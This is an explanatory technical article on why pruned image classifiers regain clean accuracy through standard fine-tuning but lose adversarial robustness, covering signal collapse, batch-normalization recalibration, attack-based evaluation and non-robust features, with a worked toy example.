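# Why standard fine-tuning restores clean accuracy after pruning but not adversarial robustness

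## Pruning, quantization and adversarial attacks: what is being measured

Neural networks that classify images hold millions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Storing and multiplying these weights can take more memory and energy than a phone or embedded chip has, so engineers compress the networks. Pruning removes some of the weights, while quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. Either method can leave accuracy on ordinary images almost unchanged, though a pruned network usually needs further training, called fine-tuning, to get back to that level.

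A network's accuracy on ordinary images is a poor guide to how it handles images someone has tampered with. Changes too small for a person to notice can make it label a cat as a truck. Special training gives a network some resistance to such changes. Pruning followed by ordinary fine-tuning usually leaves a network without that resistance, even when its accuracy on untouched images fully recovers.

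### Train, prune, fine-tune

The now common form of the routine comes from Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*. They trained a network in the usual way, then deleted every connection whose weight was close to zero, with a cut-off for each layer proportional to the standard deviation of that layer's weights. Finally, they retrained the remaining connections, starting from their existing values rather than random ones. This is magnitude pruning, which is based on the assumption that a small weight contributes little to the output. On ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million labelled training photographs, the method cut the network AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million, a sparsity (share of weights removed) of about 89%, with no loss of accuracy. Without retraining, they could remove only about half of the connections before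 accuracy began to fall.

Deleting single weights, or unstructured pruning, leaves a layer full of scattered zeros, and standard hardware gains little speed from those. Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, removed whole filters instead. A filter is a small block of weights that slides across the image and produces one map of responses. Li and colleagues scored each filter $F_j$ by the sum of the absolute values of its weights,

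$$s_j = \|F_j\|_1 = \sum_{w \in F_j} |w| ,$$

sorted the filters by score, and dropped the lowest ones. With each filter went its response map and the weights in the next layer that read that map. What remains is an ordinary network with thinner layers, and this is structured pruning. Their test bed included CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes. There they removed 34% of the computation of a network named VGG-16, and its error rate went from 6.75% to 6.60% after 40 epochs (passes through the training data) of retraining, a quarter of the original training time.

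Li and colleagues retrained exactly as they had first trained, on unmodified pictures and with the usual loss. That procedure is standard fine-tuning.

### Rounding weights instead of removing them

Quantization maps each number onto an evenly spaced grid. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, write the most common scheme, uniform quantization to $b$ bits, as

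$$\hat{x} = s\left[\operatorname{clamp}\!\left(\left\lfloor \tfrac{x}{s} \right\rceil + z;\; 0,\; 2^b - 1\right) - z\right].$$

Here $s$ is the step size, the distance between neighbouring grid points, and $z$ is a whole number that makes zero land exactly on the grid. The formula divides $x$ by the step size, rounds to the nearest whole number, shifts by $z$, clips the result to the range of the $2^b$ available values, and then undoes the shift and the division. A common step size for numbers between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is $s = (\beta - \alpha)/(2^b - 1)$.

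If weights range from −1 to 1, 8-bit quantization has a step of 2/255, about 0.008, and rounding moves each weight by at most half a step. With 4 bits, the step is 2/15, so the largest rounding error is seventeen times as big. Narrowing the range reduces rounding error but clips values outside it to the nearest edge, so choosing a range involves a tradeoff between rounding error and clipping error.

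Post-training quantization (PTQ) applies this to a finished model, with little or no data and no retraining. According to Nagel and colleagues, 8-bit PTQ usually comes close to full-precision accuracy. Quantization-aware training (QAT) simulates the rounding while the network trains or fine-tunes, so that the weights can adapt to the grid. It takes more compute than PTQ and helps mainly at lower bit widths. QAT typically also learns the step size, according to *Neural Network Quantization by Learning Low-Loss Subspaces* (2026).

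Pruning at 80% sparsity sets four in five weights to zero, whereas quantization to 8 bits keeps every weight and changes it only slightly. This is why quantized models often need no fine-tuning, and it may help explain why they often keep robustness that pruned models lose.

### Two accuracies and two losses

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) defines robust accuracy as the share that the model classifies correctly both unmodified and under every change within a stated limit. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy.

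The usual limit, called an $\ell_\infty$ limit, caps the change to each pixel value separately at some radius $\varepsilon$. For CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon$ is usually $8/255$. Image files store brightness in each colour on a scale from 0 to 255, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. In *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain that researchers choose such thresholds so that the true label stays the same. For example, a picture of a cat still plainly shows a cat after every pixel is shifted by eight levels.

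Real attackers are not limited to small changes. They can rotate a picture or put a sticker on the object. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) grant that the small-change limit is a "highly limited" model of real threats, but argue that a model which fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too. A low score under this limit is therefore more informative about robustness to real attacks than a high score.

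Training pushes a network toward whatever its loss function rewards. Write $f_\theta$ for the network with weights $\theta$, $\ell$ for the penalty on a wrong or unsure answer, and $(x_i, y_i)$ for the $N$ training images and their labels. The ordinary loss and the adversarial loss are then

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) \qquad\quad L_\varepsilon(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big).$$

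The ordinary loss $L$ is computed on each image as given, while the adversarial loss $L_\varepsilon$ is computed on the version within the radius that gives the highest loss. The unchanged image is also within the radius, so $L_\varepsilon$ is never smaller than $L$, but nothing in $L$ limits how much larger $L_\varepsilon$ can be. Two networks can therefore have the same low ordinary loss even if only one of them resists attack.

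A model trained to minimize $L$ is called standard, and one trained to minimize $L_\varepsilon$ is called robust. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made minimizing $L_\varepsilon$ practical through adversarial training, which attacks each batch of images and then updates the weights on the attacked versions. Adversarial fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an existing model for a few epochs. The paper's robust CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy, while the same architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training.

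The field has advanced a lot since then, but robust models still tend to have lower clean accuracy than standard ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models at the 8/255 budget with standard models of the same or a closely related architecture, and found that the robust models' clean accuracy was 7.6 points lower on average. The most robust model has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. This gap matters for pruning because a robust model starts with clean accuracy that ordinary training could raise.

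### How an attack works, and why its score is an upper bound

Nobody can compute the maximum in the adversarial loss exactly for a network of useful size. Researchers approximate it with a search, most often projected gradient descent (PGD). One step of PGD is

$$x^{t+1} = \operatorname{Proj}_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x^{t}), y)\big)\Big).$$

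The attacker uses only the sign of the gradient $\nabla_x$, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. The attacker moves every value by a small amount $\alpha$ in that direction, then brings any value more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to that limit ($\operatorname{Proj}_\varepsilon$). The step is then repeated from the new image. Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2/255, so the pixel value of 120 goes first to 118 or 122 and can reach its limit after four steps. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a cruder attack, takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$.

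All of this assumes the attacker knows the weights. For a pruned network, those are the weights after pruning and fine-tuning, so a fair test has to generate adversarial images against the final network rather than reuse ones made for the original.

Standard models fall quickly. Doldo and colleagues attacked an undefended ImageNet network in steps of 1/255, and the median image needed three.

When an attack fails on an image, either no harmful change exists within the limit, or one exists and the search missed it. Robust accuracy counts both cases as successes for the model, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one, and a weak attack gives a loose bound. The robust CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

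To make such scores comparable, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. Another searches for the smallest change that flips the network's answer. The last, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models, and with the more compute-intensive of AutoAttack's two settings they found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in every case but one. AutoAttack is still a popular benchmark, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks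 and variety of attacks.

The gradient-free attack is particularly useful for testing quantized models. Rounding is a step function, flat almost everywhere, so a gradient computed straight through it can be zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. A model can look robust for that reason alone. RobustBench therefore excludes models whose gradients vanish, and Croce and colleagues give input quantization as an example of a cause.

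### Standard and robust starting models

"Standard fine-tuning does not restore robustness" runs together two claims, and they need different evidence.

A standard model has almost no adversarial robustness before pruning, so fine-tuning has nothing to restore. In *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, a review of the conflicting results, Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023) describe an early experiment in which neither the pruned network nor the original could withstand PGD. In this case, a near-zero robustness score after pruning and fine-tuning does not show that either step did damage.

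The other claim concerns robust models, which have something to lose. Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, tested both starting points side by side. They pruned filters from a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 and measured it before and after standard fine-tuning:

| Model before pruning | Clean / robust accuracy after pruning | Clean / robust accuracy after standard fine-tuning |
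|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.68% / 0.00% | 89.74% / 0.00% |
| Robust | 74.95% / 35.31% | 89.31% / 3.26% |

After fine-tuning, the two networks perform almost alike, but only the robust one (second row) has lost robustness. The standard network's robust accuracy was zero throughout. After pruning, the robust network still classified more than a third of the test images correctly under attack. During fine-tuning, its clean accuracy rose by 14 points, but it lost nearly all of that robustness. Any explanation has to account for this loss.

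Low robust accuracy can also be misleading. If a network is so badly damaged that it predicts the same class for every image, no attack can change its predictions. With ten equally common classes, its clean and robust accuracy are therefore both 10%, the same as chance. An excellent standard model can have lower robust accuracy, because an attack can reduce it to zero. Mądry and colleagues saw small networks end up always predicting one class when they trained them against PGD.

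Thorsteinsson and colleagues report a similar case on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures that also has ten classes. Their pruned robust model had 14.40% robust accuracy before standard fine-tuning and 16.26% after. Its clean accuracy before fine-tuning was only 16.68%, so pruning had left a network that could barely classify anything, and its robustness came mostly from giving the same answer whatever the input. The robust accuracy figures alone therefore cannot show that fine-tuning did no harm, and they need to be read alongside the same network's clean accuracy.

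There are two competing explanations for the missing robustness. In *Towards Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2019) attribute it to the fine-tuning loss, which includes no adversarial examples, so training does nothing to keep the weights robust. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) attribute it to the network's structure. When a few filters or directions dominate a layer, the layer amplifies small input changes along them, regardless of how the network came to have that structure. Other work holds that pruning can help robustness. In 2021 experiments reviewed by Pavlitska and colleagues, Jordao and Pedrini found better robustness after pruning and fine-tuning, though they did not test with PGD. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) offers a proof, for reinforcement learning,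 that pruning alone improves the robustness that can be mathematically guaranteed.

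## How fine-tuning brings clean accuracy back

Heavy pruning can cut a network's accuracy from over 90% to the level of guessing, yet a few epochs of fine-tuning often restore most of it. The original training took much longer, so pruning probably leaves much of what the network learned in place. Pruning also makes the signals inside the network too weak, and some of the recovery comes from correcting their strength, which doesn't require changing any weights. The rest comes from relearning, in which the weights change. Only relearning gives the network new features, the patterns it detects in an image, so the share of the recovery that comes from relearning matters for robustness.

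### How pruning makes the signal fade

A unit in a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. The sum, called an activation, differs from image to image, and later layers tell images apart by these differences. Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning*, attribute most of the accuracy loss from pruning to a fall in the variance of activations, which measures how much they differ. If the inputs $H_i$ are independent of each other and average zero, the variance of a pruned activation $X'$ is

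$$\operatorname{Var}(X') = \sum_{i \in S} w_i^2 \operatorname{Var}(H_i),$$

where $S$ is the set of surviving weights. No term in the sum is negative, so removing weights can only lower it. The size of the drop depends on the squares of the removed weights, and magnitude pruning takes the smallest ones.

Suppose a layer's weights follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Cutting the smallest 80% then means cutting every weight between $-t$ and $t$, with $t \approx 1.28$. The share of the squared weight norm (the sum of all squared weights) that disappears is

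$$\int_{-t}^{t} w^2 \varphi(w)\, dw = 0.80 - 2t\,\varphi(t) \approx 0.80 - 0.45 = 0.35,$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve. If all inputs vary equally, the activation keeps 65% of its variance with only 20% of its weights. Removing 80% of the weights at random would have left about 20% of the variance.

One such loss does little harm, but the next layer receives the weakened signal and removes another 35% of the remaining variance. After ten layers with no correction, only $0.65^{10}$, or about 1.3%, of the original variance is left. The result depends heavily on sparsity. By the same calculation, about 48% of the variance remains after ten layers at 50% sparsity, and only 0.03% at 90%.

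Many image networks contain a component that could prevent this fading. Batch normalization rescales each channel, the map of responses from one filter, to a standard mean and spread. During training it uses the mean and variance of the current batch of images. Once training is over, it uses running averages stored along the way:

$$Z = \gamma\,\frac{X - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + c}} + \beta.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the stored mean and variance, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned scale and shift, and $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

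After pruning, $\sigma^2$ still describes the unpruned network. In the 80% example, the standard deviation of $X$ has dropped to $\sqrt{0.65} \approx 0.81$ of its old value, but the layer still divides by the old one, so its output is also too weak by that factor. Dividing by the new standard deviation would have undone the loss before it reached the next layer. Instead, the losses multiply. If layer $\ell$ passes on a fraction $\eta_\ell$ of the variance that would otherwise have come through, the last of $L$ layers has

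$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Z'_L)}{\operatorname{Var}(Z_L)} = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \eta_\ell .$$

A loss of 10% per layer leaves only $0.9^{25} \approx 7\%$ after 25 layers. Eventually all images produce nearly the same activations and get the same label, which Saikumar and Varghese call signal collapse. When they removed 90% of the weights from ResNet-20, a small image network, it assigned over 99.4% of CIFAR-10 test images to a single class.

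Real networks do not meet the assumptions behind these formulas. In most layers, an earlier step has removed the negative values from the inputs, so the inputs do not average zero. Different filters also often respond to the same parts of an image, so they are not independent. The product also leaves out skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it and add it to the output, so some of the signal avoids the loss. In MobileNet, a compact network for phones, Saikumar and Varghese found that the variance at 90% sparsity fell below a tenth of its original value only after layer 22. The Gaussian calculation correctly predicts that the variance shrinks, but it greatly overstates the speed, reaching that level in three layers.

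### Correcting the statistics without changing a weight

If outdated statistics cause much of the damage, then updating them should repair it. Saikumar and Varghese tested this by running 50 batches of 128 training images through the pruned network and computing, for each channel, a new mean and variance over the set $B$ of calibration data:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{n \in B} X'(n), \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{n \in B}\big(X'(n) - \hat\mu\big)^2 .$$

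These replace the stored values, while the surviving weights, $\gamma$, and $\beta$ do not change. The procedure, called REFLOW, is a form of batch-normalization recalibration and needs neither labels nor gradients. The last column below is the accuracy regained divided by the accuracy lost to pruning.

| Network and data | Sparsity | Unpruned | Pruned | Recalibrated | Share of loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
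| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 91.57% | 88.44% | 90.66% | 71% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 80% | 91.57% | 54.01% | 78.50% | 65% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 91.57% | 11.79% | 49.16% | 47% |
| MobileNet, ImageNet | 50% | 71.96% | 62.61% | 70.48% | 84% |
| MobileNet, ImageNet | 70% | 71.96% | 6.78% | 61.54% | 84% |
| MobileNet, ImageNet | 80% | 71.96% | 0.11% | 43.37% | 60% |

Larger networks recovered even more accuracy. At 80% sparsity, recalibration raised ResNet-152's ImageNet accuracy from 0.9% to 68.2% and ResNeXt-101's from about 4% to 78.9%. A network with very low accuracy after pruning can therefore still contain most of what it needs to classify images.

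Correcting one layer at a time further supported the idea that losses accumulate with depth. In MobileNet, starting with the last layers brought large gains early on, while starting with the first layers helped little until the correction reached the deeper layers.

Saikumar and Varghese go further and call signal collapse the root cause of the accuracy loss, with the choice of weights playing a minor role. Part of their evidence is that more elaborate ways of choosing weights beat magnitude pruning by at most two points. But the elaborate method they examined most closely picked almost exactly the same weights as magnitude pruning, so the comparison is a poor test of whether the choice matters. Random pruning did far worse. At 80% sparsity, MobileNet was still 29 points short of its original accuracy after recalibration.

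Recalibration was already known to help. Lazarevich, Kozlov and Malinin (2021), in *Post-training deep neural network pruning via layer-wise calibration*, combined it with correcting the weights and choosing a sparsity for each layer. Many ImageNet models pruned this way to 50% sparsity lost no more than several percentage points of accuracy without any fine-tuning.

Ordinary fine-tuning usually includes this repair, because batch normalization uses the statistics of each new batch and updates its stored averages as training images pass through the pruned network. These updates can still leave the averages wrong. In *Input-Layer Starvation*, Biswas (2026) studied small networks that detect attacks in internet traffic, removing 80% of the weights in every layer, which left only 38 in the first, and then fine-tuning for eight epochs. The average F1 score across classes, which penalizes both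 missed attacks and false alarms, fell from 0.542 to 0.271. Some stored means in the first layer were still wrong by up to 0.8 standard deviations. Recomputing the statistics without changing the weights brought the score to within 0.039 of the original. Poor accuracy after fine-tuning therefore does not always mean that the weights have failed to adapt.

### Repairing each channel separately

Pruning rarely damages a layer evenly. When one cut-off applies to the whole network, some channels keep most of their weights while others in the same layer lose nearly all of them. Zhan, Chen and Hu (2026), in *Adaptive Signal Resuscitation*, therefore correct each channel separately before recalibrating. Their method, ASR, compares a channel's variance in the unpruned network, $v_{d,i}$, with its variance after pruning, $v_{p,i}$. Multiplying the channel's weights by $\hat r_i = \sqrt{v_{d,i}/v_{p,i}}$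 would restore the original variance, but in a nearly dead channel this would mostly amplify noise. ASR therefore uses a more cautious factor,

$$r_i = a_i \hat r_i + (1 - a_i), \qquad a_i = \frac{v_{p,i}}{v_{p,i} + \lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the median pruned variance in the layer. Suppose that median is 0.25 and every channel originally had variance 1. A channel now at 0.25 would need a factor of 2 for full correction and gets 1.5. A nearly dead one at 0.0025 would need a factor of 20 and gets about 1.2. ASR also adjusts each channel's mean, and it estimates all of these corrections from 64 images.

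Zhan and colleagues tested ASR on several networks. Their ResNet-50 results show that lightweight repair can work well but can also fail suddenly. Imagenette has ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, while CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes.

| Data | Sparsity | Unpruned | No repair | Recalibration only | ASR and recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70% | 93.33% | 10.87% | 88.58% | 89.25% |
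| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 93.33% | 10.00% | 28.04% | 55.59% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70% | 75.05% | 1.17% | 58.18% | 58.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 75.05% | 1.00% | 4.01% | 6.88% |
| Imagenette | 90% | 98.22% | 22.05% | 86.39% | 82.98% |

ASR's large gain on CIFAR-10 at 90% sparsity is surprising because batch normalization divides each channel by its own standard deviation. If the stored statistics were exact, multiplying a channel by any positive number would barely change its output. ASR probably helps by giving recalibration a better starting point when few images are available. The table uses 20 batches, and Zhan and colleagues report that the gap between methods narrows with more batches. On VGG-16, which has no skip connections, recalibration alone beat ASR at 90% sparsity on all three datasets.

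The sparsity at which label-free repair stops working also depends on how the removed weights are spread across layers. A follow-up paper, *How Sparsity Allocation Shapes Label-Free Post-Pruning Recoverability* (Zhan, Hu and He, 2026), compared two ways of dividing the sparsity among layers while keeping the repair method fixed. It puts this point at around 92–93% sparsity for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. At 92.5%, with the better allocation, recalibration alone reached 4.70% accuracy and a version of ASR with limits on its correction factors reached 25.96%. A single epoch of fine-tuning with labels reached 71.49%.

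DenseNet-121, in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier ones, reached its limit at a lower sparsity. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy after recalibration dropped from 37.76% at 70% sparsity to 3.81% at 80%. The sparsity at which a network needs full retraining therefore depends on its architecture, the difficulty of the task and how the pruning is distributed.

### Retraining a fifth of a percent of the network

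Training only a few parameters is a middle option between recalibration and full fine-tuning. Zimmer, Andoni and colleagues (2023), in *PERP*, pruned a ResNet-50 with 26 million parameters and retrained only its biases (constants added to a unit's sum) and the scales and shifts of batch normalization. These make up about 0.21% of the parameters, yet training them for one epoch on ImageNet recovered much of the lost accuracy. In an early version of the paper, training the batch-normalization parameters nearly matched full retraining up to 70% sparsity. Full retraining did better at high sparsity.

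Zimmer and colleagues think pruning disturbs features but that most of them survive. They illustrate this with an AlexNet filter that responds to the outline of a dog. After pruning, the filter still responds to the dog's back, but more faintly. If most features survive in this form, a small adjustment to each channel can make them useful again.

Their experiments with language models show that accuracy can collapse even without outdated statistics. These models use layer normalization, which computes its mean and variance afresh for every input. Removing half the weights of the 13-billion-parameter model OPT-13B still raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 10.12 to 11,559. Retraining only the biases, 0.02% of the parameters, brought it down to 13.29. Signal collapse through batch normalization therefore can't be the only way pruning disables a network that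 still holds most of its knowledge.

### How much is rescaling and how much is relearning

At moderate sparsity, rescaling can account for most of the recovery. MobileNet regained 84% of its lost accuracy at both 50% and 70% sparsity while its weights stayed fixed. At extreme sparsity, most of the recovery comes from relearning. In the ResNet-50 experiment at 92.5% sparsity, accuracy started at 1%. Recalibration added fewer than 4 percentage points and ASR added about 25, while one epoch of fine-tuning added about 70.

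Retraining only the normalization parameters leaves the filters fixed, but training on labelled images can still turn each channel up, down or off. Zimmer and colleagues point to earlier research which found that training these parameters alone gives even a network of random filters significant accuracy. Such retraining could therefore make a network rely more on non-robust features, which predict the label on clean images but can reverse when the input changes slightly.

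Rescaling also cannot easily explain why the robust network that Thorsteinsson and colleagues pruned caught up with the standard one in clean accuracy during standard fine-tuning. Recalibration is meant to restore the network as it was before pruning, and a robust network normally has lower clean accuracy than a standard one. That the robust network caught up suggests it learned to classify differently, which would also fit its loss of robustness.

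A direct test would be to prune a robust network, recalibrate it without fine-tuning, and attack it, but no published study seems to have measured robust accuracy after recalibration alone. The nearest evidence comes from pruned networks that were not repaired. In *Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?* (2019), robust ResNet-18 networks pruned without retraining fell to 10% clean and 10% robust accuracy in almost all cases, the chance-level scores of a network that gives every image the same label. Pavlitska and colleagues conclude from their review that omitting retraining strongly weakens robustness, but signal collapse could produce the same result even if the robust features had survived.

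The effect of recalibration cannot be determined from theory alone. In the 80% example, dividing by the new standard deviation makes a layer's response to both the image and an attacker's changes about 1.24 times as strong. The network would therefore become better at telling images apart but also more sensitive to tampering. If robust accuracy still returned with clean accuracy, pruning must have left the robust features largely intact, and fine-tuning would have caused any later loss. The choice of calibration images could also affect the result, because adversarial training computes its stored statistics largely from attacked images.

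Standard fine-tuning keeps updating every surviving weight to reduce the ordinary loss even after the scale is right. It does this even at 50% sparsity, where recalibration would recover most of the lost accuracy. Zimmer and colleagues found that retrained networks can stay close to their pruned versions, which suggests that many features also survive retraining. But we can't tell from clean accuracy alone whether these are the robust features.

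## First explanation: the ordinary loss gives no reason to keep robustness

Sehwag and colleagues attribute the lack of robustness to the fine-tuning loss, which does not include attacked images. A weight change that lowers this loss counts as an improvement even if it lets an attacker change every prediction.

The lack of protection for robustness does not by itself explain a drop as steep as the one Thorsteinsson and colleagues measured. Ordinary images would also have to contain patterns that predict the label well but break under tiny changes, so that fine-tuning could learn them.

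### Patterns that predict the label but break under attack

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that such patterns are common. They treat a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst change $\delta$ in an allowed set $\Delta$:

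$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0 .$$

A non-robust feature predicts the label on clean inputs but not under adversarial perturbation. The ordinary loss is measured only on clean inputs, so a non-robust feature lowers it as much as an equally predictive robust one.

The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tests whether a network can learn from non-robust features alone. The researchers picked a random new class for each CIFAR-10 training picture, altered the picture slightly until a standard model assigned it to that class, and stored it under the new label. For example, a picture of a dog might be labeled "cat", although a person would still see a dog. A new network trained only on these pictures classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images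 correctly, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training and 10% for guessing. What a person could see in the training pictures had almost nothing to do with their labels, so the network must have learned mostly from the small alterations.

Some of that 63.3% could have come from robust features, because the alterations may also have shifted those slightly toward the new class. A stricter version of the experiment controlled for this by giving every picture of a given class the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer and relying on it would have lowered accuracy. The network still reached 43.7%. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeats the relabelling test on five medical image collections and finds useful non-robust features there too.

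In a second experiment, more directly relevant to fine-tuning, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features a robust model used, then trained a new network on them with the ordinary loss. The attack had a small limit on the total change to an image, not on the change to each pixel.

| Training data, ordinary loss throughout | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
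| Original images | 95.25% | 4.49% |
| Images rebuilt from a robust model's features | 85.40% | 48.20% |
| Images rebuilt from a standard model's features | 87.68% | 0.82% |

The ordinary loss can therefore produce a fairly robust network when the data contain few fragile patterns. But standard fine-tuning uses ordinary images, and training on these with the ordinary loss harms robustness.

### Disputes over the feature account

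Some attacks succeed without exploiting a useful pattern. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use non-robust features from those that use "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for such bugs. The loss explanation can also account for them, since the ordinary loss gives no reason to remove them.

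Non-robust features are also less dependable than the early experiments suggest. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images that robust models classify better than standard ones, and traces the standard models' errors to non-robust features that mislead without any attacker. Such features can still lower the loss, because they only have to help on average. The same paper cites a 2023 argument that they are shortcuts useful only in supervised learning, where a network trains on labelled examples. Standard fine-tuning after pruning is normally supervised, so this limit matters little here.

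Gorton and Lewis (2025) offer a rival account in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. A network in superposition represents more features than it has units, so the features' directions overlap. The overlap does little harm on normal images because only a few features are active at once. But an attacker can shift many features slightly at the same time, and the small overlaps add up to a large error. On this view, a network could learn from the relabelled pictures because the alterations carried overlapping traces of ordinary, useful features.

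In toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 hidden units, adversarial training roughly halved the interference between features compared with standard training. The evidence from real networks is indirect, because nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a ResNet-18 and observe the effect on robustness.

Gorton and Lewis suggest a different reason why the loss matters. In their account, ordinary training reduces the average interference between features, while adversarial training reduces the worst case. If they are right, standard fine-tuning would let harmful overlap return. Pruning might add to the problem, since a network with fewer units may have to pack its features more tightly.

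### A worked example

A small model shows how much robustness ordinary training can give up for a little clean accuracy. The model comes from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), with specific numbers filled in here. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. A hundred weak features each follow a normal distribution with mean $0.3y$ and variance 1. An attacker may shift every feature by up to 0.6.

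A classifier that reads only the sign of $x_1$ is right 95% of the time. Moving $+1$ down by 0.6 leaves $+0.4$, so the attack cannot change the sign, and robust accuracy is also 95%.

The best classifier on clean data adds up the evidence from all the features. In log-odds, the sign of $x_1$ is worth $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$, and a weak feature with value $x_i$ is worth $0.6\,x_i$:

$$\text{score} = 2.94\,\operatorname{sign}(x_1) + 0.6\sum_{i=2}^{101} x_i .$$

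Suppose the true label is $+1$; the other case mirrors it. The weak features then contribute $0.6 \times 100 \times 0.3 = 18$ on average, with a standard deviation of $0.6 \times \sqrt{100} = 6$. With $\Phi(z)$ for the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below $z$, clean accuracy is

$$0.95\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{18+2.94}{6}\right) + 0.05\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{18-2.94}{6}\right) = 0.95\,\Phi(3.49) + 0.05\,\Phi(2.51) \approx 99.9\% .$$

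The attacker shifts every weak feature down by 0.6, which moves its mean from $0.3$ to $-0.3$. The weak features now contribute $-18$ on average, far more than the strong feature can outweigh:

$$0.95\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{-18+2.94}{6}\right) + 0.05\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{-18-2.94}{6}\right) = 0.95\,\Phi(-2.51) + 0.05\,\Phi(-3.49) \approx 0.6\% .$$

Suppose we prune 50 of the weak features and refit the rest on clean data. The weak features are independent given the label, so the best weight for each remaining weak feature is still 0.6. Together they contribute 9 on average, with a standard deviation of $0.6\sqrt{50} \approx 4.24$. Clean accuracy is $0.95\,\Phi(2.82) + 0.05\,\Phi(1.43) \approx 99.4\%$, and robust accuracy is $0.95\,\Phi(-1.43) + 0.05\,\Phi(-2.82) \approx 7\%$. The last row of the table repeats the calculation with 90 weak features pruned.

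| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature only | 95% | 95% |
| Best on clean data, 100 weak features | 99.9% | 0.6% |
| Refitted on clean data, 50 weak features | 99.4% | 7% |
| Refitted on clean data, 10 weak features | 95.8% | 69% |

The sign-only classifier represents the robust model. Pruning half the weak features has no effect on it, because it gave them no weight. Refitting then raises its clean accuracy by 4.4 points and cuts its robust accuracy from 95% to 7%. The pruned robust network of Thorsteinsson and colleagues changed in the same way, and in the toy model refitting causes all of the loss in robustness.

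The toy model differs from real pruning in the last row, where removing most of the fragile features leaves the refitted classifier fairly robust. Pruning a real network removes weights, but the fragile patterns stay in the images, and fine-tuning can adjust the remaining weights to use them again.

No training method could have avoided this trade-off in the toy problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean accuracy $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most $19\delta$, which is about 12% at 99.4% clean accuracy. An attacked input whose strong feature is correct looks exactly like a clean input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier that labels the attacked input correctly must therefore mislabel the clean one, and attacked inputs of this kind are 19 times as common.

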